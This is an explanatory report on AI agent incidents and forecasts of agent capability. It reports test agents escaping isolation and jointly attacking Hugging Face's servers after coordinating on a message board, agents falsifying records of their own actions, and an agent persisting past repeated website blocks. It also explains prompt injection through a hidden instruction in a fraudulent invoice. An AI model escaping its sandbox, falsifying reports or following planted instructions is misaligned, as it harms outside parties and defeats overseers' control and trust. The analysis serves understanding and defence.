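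Smaller incidents probably also go unnoticed, since OpenAI needed about a week to trace even an attack by 700 agents to its own test. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The problem is therefore not specific to OpenAI, and the timing suggests that one company's disclosure may prompt others to look harder for their own incidents.

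In the Hugging Face case, METR says only that OpenAI started at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, about 6% of them used the message board and 3.5% joined the attack. The total could be far higher, which would make both shares much lower.

Even an exact count would not reliably predict the result of the next test, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. If no agent had started the board, there might have been no attack. A company could run the same test several times without trouble and then have hundreds of agents misbehave at once.

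A firm can't learn much about rare failures from its own experience. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a serious failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 300 invoices without a serious failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. To show with the same confidence that serious failures happen in fewer than one run in 10,000, the firm would need about 30,000 runs without one. A failure rate of one in 10,000 may be acceptable if the failure is a late reminder to a customer, but not if it is a deleted ledger.

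### People who misuse agents

In the incidents so far, nobody asked the agent to do harm. Criminals do use agents to do harm, and they also benefit when agents become cheaper and more persistent. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Hugging Face concluded from its own case that agents lower the cost of a prolonged attack and carry it out at machine speed.

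AI agents can make known attacks more common by lowering their cost. Suppose a method works on one target in 1,000 and brings in $5,000 when it does, or $5 per attempt on average. The method loses money if each attempt takes $20 of a criminal's time, but makes money if an agent can do it for $1. It then becomes profitable to use against every company with the same weakness, including small firms that were never worth a hacker's time.

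Ordinary precautions still help. If better security reduces the success rate to one in 10,000, an attempt brings in only 50 cents on average, so even the $1 attack loses money. But many small firms are slow to install updates or replace old systems.

Defenders can use agents too, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will benefit more. Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion with the help of AI, and used agents to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It initially tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands, so it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers. Safeguards can therefore slow down a victim if they can't distinguish it from an attacker, and the attacker may be using a model without safeguards.

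### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A criminal can misuse an agent without controlling it. In the agent loop, the scaffold adds whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that contains the user's request. The contents of a web page, an email or an invoice therefore reach the model alongside its real instructions, and the model may follow a command that someone has hidden in them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues explain that it is particularly hard to defend against because it arrives through material that neither the user nor the developer controls.

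Suppose a fraudster sends the furniture firm an invoice that looks like its usual supplier's, with a hidden instruction to use a new bank account. The damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do:

| The agent's permissions | What the hidden instruction can cause |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and summarise them | A misleading summary, which a clerk may notice |
| Change supplier records | A false account number that the next payment will use |
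| Make payments | The firm sends $5,400 to the fraudster |

The model and the hidden instruction are the same in all three rows. Bengio and colleagues name three features of an agent's surroundings that affect how much harm it could do if people lost control of it: its permissions, its access to resources such as the internet, and how critical the systems around it are. The same features determine how much an attacker gains by hijacking the agent.

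Fake invoices fooled clerks long before agents existed, and firms learned to confirm a new account number by phone. The same rule works for an agent if the payment software enforces it, because a hidden instruction can't make that software skip the call. The rule reduces the savings from using an agent, because someone has to make the call. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may face pressure to cut back on such limits when they are costly.

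Agents can also receive unwanted instructions from one another without any outside attacker. METR suggests that the agents at OpenAI may have treated requests on the message board as instructions, and OpenAI found that the agents did not always distrust goals passed on by other agents. A firm that lets one agent read outside emails and another make payments could therefore still be at risk if the second agent trusts the first.

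### Do ordinary limits contain the danger?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an AI system's capabilities matter less than how much power people give it. Organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and they can limit an AI system's access, monitor it and keep ways to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor think defences against misuse belong mainly with the potential targets. For example, scam filters work whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

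Much of the evidence supports them. Lemkin was able to restore his data, and Hugging Face handled the intrusion with familiar measures, such as replacing credentials and rebuilding the affected machines. The survey of deployed systems described earlier also found that many firms limit what agents may do without human involvement.

OpenAI says that even in the Hugging Face attack, the models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review that it uses in its products. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that the tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's scaffold and standing instructions. OpenAI also estimates that the automatic review would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. It made both estimates itself after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

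But Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI switched those limits off. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best when the organisation that deploys an agent also bears the harm from its mistakes, as a firm does when its agent pays the wrong supplier. OpenAI had less to lose from an attack on someone else's servers, and it was relying on its test environment being isolated, but that isolation failed.

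OpenAI also had warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the testing. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team repaired the system, and testing resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Poor communication between teams is a familiar cause of accidents, and companies know how to improve it, so in that sense this was an ordinary technological failure. It also shows that a company can have good precautions and still not use them in time.

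The Medicare case is harder to reconcile with the argument. The agent had an ordinary research task, and the website blocked it several times. A person looking for statistics would probably have given up, so the site's owners may never have needed stronger protection against curious researchers. Persistent agents make it less safe to assume that blocked visitors will give up.

In 2023, Chan and colleagues considered a related argument, that frequent failures will discourage companies from deploying these systems, but they expected hype and investment to outweigh this effect. So far, ordinary precautions have been better at limiting the damage from these incidents than at preventing them. That is reassuring when an agent deletes a database that has a backup, but much less so when an agent has access to a power grid.

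### Who is responsible

Chan and colleagues insist that calling a system an agent does not shift responsibility away from people. They compare the situation to employment, where a court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring if an employee causes harm.

The failures that Bengio and colleagues list include a simple case involving text, in which Air Canada's chatbot told a bereaved passenger about a reduced fare that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

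That case was easy in that the passenger was the airline's customer and anyone could read the false statement. An agent can harm strangers, and it may take weeks to work out what it did. Bengio and colleagues expect liability to be especially difficult when several agents are involved, because it can be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred. For example, agents had falsified the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts METR examined. The tests were small and the falsifications were easy to spot, but a court that relies on such records would need to know that they are accurate.

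CyberScoop reports that 15 US state attorneys general wrote a letter in August 2026 asking OpenAI for more details about the attack on Hugging Face, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. The warnings from May and June could be used to argue that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI could reply that agents reaching the internet during a test did not make an attack by hundreds of them foreseeable. It has said that some of the signals could have led to an earlier response only "with the benefit of hindsight".

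The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law could be difficult to apply to a case like this one, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. The Next Web reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work, since OpenAI never released it. An agent can harm outsiders while its developer is still testing it, whereas regulating the released product makes some sense for a text generator, because text that stays inside a laboratory has no outside readers to mislead.

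## Forecasts of what agents will do and when

To estimate when agents will be able to take on larger jobs, forecasters mostly extend the trend in time horizons, model how AI speeds up AI research, or ask experts. Their dates for similar-sounding milestones range from next year to the middle of the century.

### Extending the trend

The simplest forecasting method takes METR's latest 50% horizon on software tasks, about 40 hours, and assumes it will keep doubling. A work month of about 167 hours is roughly four times that long, and a work year of 2,000 hours is 50 times as long. The table uses two doubling times from METR, the recent 3.6 months and the seven months it found in 2025.

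| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work month | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Work year | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |

If growth is counted from November 2026, agents would reach a time horizon of one work year in summer 2028 at the faster rate and in early 2030 at the slower one. If the true horizon today is only 20 hours, each date would be later by one doubling time, so the growth rate matters more than the starting point.

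The calculation assumes that the trend stays steady, that longer tasks are comparable to the ones METR has measured, and that a 50% chance of success is good enough.

METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it reports no evidence of a slowdown since. But growth that will eventually level off can look exponential at first, so a good fit doesn't rule out a later slowdown.

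Long projects are hard to compare with short tasks because people organise them differently. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) points out that several people can usually divide a month-long project but can hardly share the debugging of one failing test. If year-long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that consistently finish 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Going from a work month to a work year could then require little new ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

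For many uses, 50% success is too low. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon, so reaching the same task length at 80% success would take about 3.3 more doublings. If that ratio holds, a firm that needs 80% success on month-long tasks will have to wait about 19 months at the faster rate, compared with 7 months for 50% success.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, but Cotra chose a higher figure because growth might have accelerated. Five weeks after the forecast, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative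 and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

Faisal reports a 40-hour horizon for GPT-6 Astra in November, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. At the current rate, growing from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months. So the January median was too low, and the March correction probably went too far. The judgment about March is less certain, because newer models may have longer horizons than GPT-6 Astra and because Cotra expected METR to have trouble measuring horizons this long.

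*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's numerical predictions with what had happened and estimated that progress had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted. In August the group revised this to between 70% and 90%. At 75% of the predicted pace, events that the scenario places a year after its start would take 16 months.

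The group graded its own predictions, and the result depends on which ones it counts and how it averages them. By Naam's comparison with OpenAI's internal records, the scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times too long. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year at that time, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

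Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and took part in a forecasting panel, compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected somewhat more progress than occurred. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

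In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Much mathematical work is verifiable, so forecasts for nursing administration or sales aren't necessarily as far off.

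### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

Extending a trend leaves out the possibility that agents will speed up the research that produces better agents. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model by Thomas Kwa in which this happens in a loop:

1. AI can do a share *f* of the tasks in AI research. Kwa guesses that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026.
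2. People work only on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labour by 1/(1 − *f*).
3. This labour, together with computing power, produces more efficient AI.
4. Better AI can do a larger share of the tasks, so *f* rises and the loop repeats.

The second step repeats the bottleneck argument, except that the bottleneck shrinks over time. In Kwa's median result, AI can do 99% of the research by 2032. The date depends most on how quickly further software improvements become harder to find and on how much better AI has to get before it can take over more tasks. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes the inputs as educated guesses.

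The feedback is weaker than the second step suggests, because researchers also need computing power to run experiments. In the model, research output is proportional to labour raised to an exponent. When AI does 90% of the tasks, effective labour is ten times what it would be without AI. With an exponent of 0.2, which is near the middle of Kwa's range, research output is only about 1.6 times as high (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58).

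The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model with 33 parameters. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. Kwa notes that changing one parameter, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can move the forecast for that milestone from 2028 to 2049.

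In August the AI Futures Project therefore gave the most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the Automated Coder would correspond to making them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

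The forecast date depends heavily on today's speedup, which nobody has measured well. METR's second experiment with developers suggested a speedup of at most 1.2, though METR thought this was too low, and in April Anthropic's staff estimated their own at about 4. With the other two numbers unchanged, the forecast is spring 2029 for a speedup of 1.2 and autumn 2027 for 4.

### The AI Futures Project's new dates

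AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest recent change came in November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which they define as the point where a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

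They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement among these dates means less than it seems to, because much of the evidence comes from one company over a short period. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

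A result that surprising could mean the model was wrong or the estimate is too high. METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, but they think it very unlikely that such errors would overturn their main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model had failed.

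Kwa's simpler model gives another reason for caution. If the speedup equals the multiple of effective labour raised to the power 0.2, a 1.7-fold speedup would take about 14 times as much effective labour. With the highest power in Kwa's range, 0.35, it would take four to five times as much, close to what Anthropic's staff reported for coding alone. Either agents already help a great deal, labour matters more than Kwa assumed, or AI explains less of the acceleration than METR guessed.

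Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that research at Anthropic has accelerated but argues that computing power for experiments probably contributed. Tadepalli also distinguishes automating AI research from matching experts in every other field. Matching those experts may require data from their fields that AI researchers can't generate on their own computers. METR's assessment covers only AI research, so it isn't evidence of how hard matching experts in other fields would be.

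Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if more AI labour has already doubled the speed of progress, computing power can't limit progress as tightly as some economists have claimed. It could still become a tight limit later, as labour grows faster than the supply of chips. Davidson therefore moved strongly towards an early date for automated AI research, but only moderately towards the view that progress will keep accelerating afterwards.

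### Asking experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) has much later dates. Its survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked when most of its panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
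- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. News reports often leave out that assumption. Combining the experts' medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 and 20% by 2039.

The same panel underestimated how fast time horizons would grow. The median expert expected the best 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, but at METR's current growth rate it would be reached in about October 2026. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's long-range dates are also too late,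 though predicting results on software tests requires different knowledge from predicting changes in every office occupation.

Anthropic surveyed its own staff and US adults about what AI will be able to do by 2030. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by then. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by that date, compared with 5% of US workers. According to a Korean summary of the survey, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the sample was 10,980 US adults and 1,334 staff, questioned in August.

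Anthropic's staff use stronger models and do work that suits those models, so they could be better informed or too ready to generalise from their own jobs. They may also have a financial interest in the company's success. In both groups, though, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

### Why the dates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from the wording. METR's trend concerns software tasks with a 50% chance of success, while the institute's milestone requires top-level performance in every non-physical occupation, so its date depends on the last occupation AI masters. If AI beat the best accountants, programmers and translators in 2028 but could not match a good hostage negotiator until 2045, it would not reach the milestone until 2045. A horizon of a work year in 2028 is therefore compatible with AGI in 2050.

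Slow adoption explains little of this gap, because the definition requires only that the system be for sale, not that anyone use it. But waiting for most of the panel to agree could add some delay.

But wording can't explain the whole difference. The AI Futures Project's milestone of automating all white-collar work is at least roughly as demanding as the institute's, and its forecasters give that milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028. The answers from the institute's panel imply about a 20% chance by 2039. Some of the disagreement may come from timing, since the institute surveyed its panel six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The rest is a dispute about whether automated AI research will quickly lead to AI that can do everything else.

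### Capability and use

A forecast of what agents can do is different from a forecast of how much work people will give them. Under the institute's definition, an agent that costs $150 an hour could count as matching a clerk who costs $30, but the furniture firm would have little reason to replace the clerk unless the agent did the work much faster or better.

Todd found that most groups underestimated AI's abilities over the past 18 months, but notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasts of sales were too low. Superforecasters expected the combined sales of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. Companies can evidently spend a lot on AI before it has a visible effect on the economy.

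Researchers need repeated tests on comparable tasks to forecast capability, at the success rate a user requires and in many occupations besides software. They also need tests of judgment, for which METR has no growth rate to extend. To forecast use, they need records of what share of each business process agents complete, what it costs to check their work, and how quickly firms change permissions and staffing. Todd reports that most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 and that the actual figure was 5.7%. "Assist" can mean that a chatbot drafted an email, so a firm could not work out from even an accurate forecast of that number how many invoices agents will process from start to finish.
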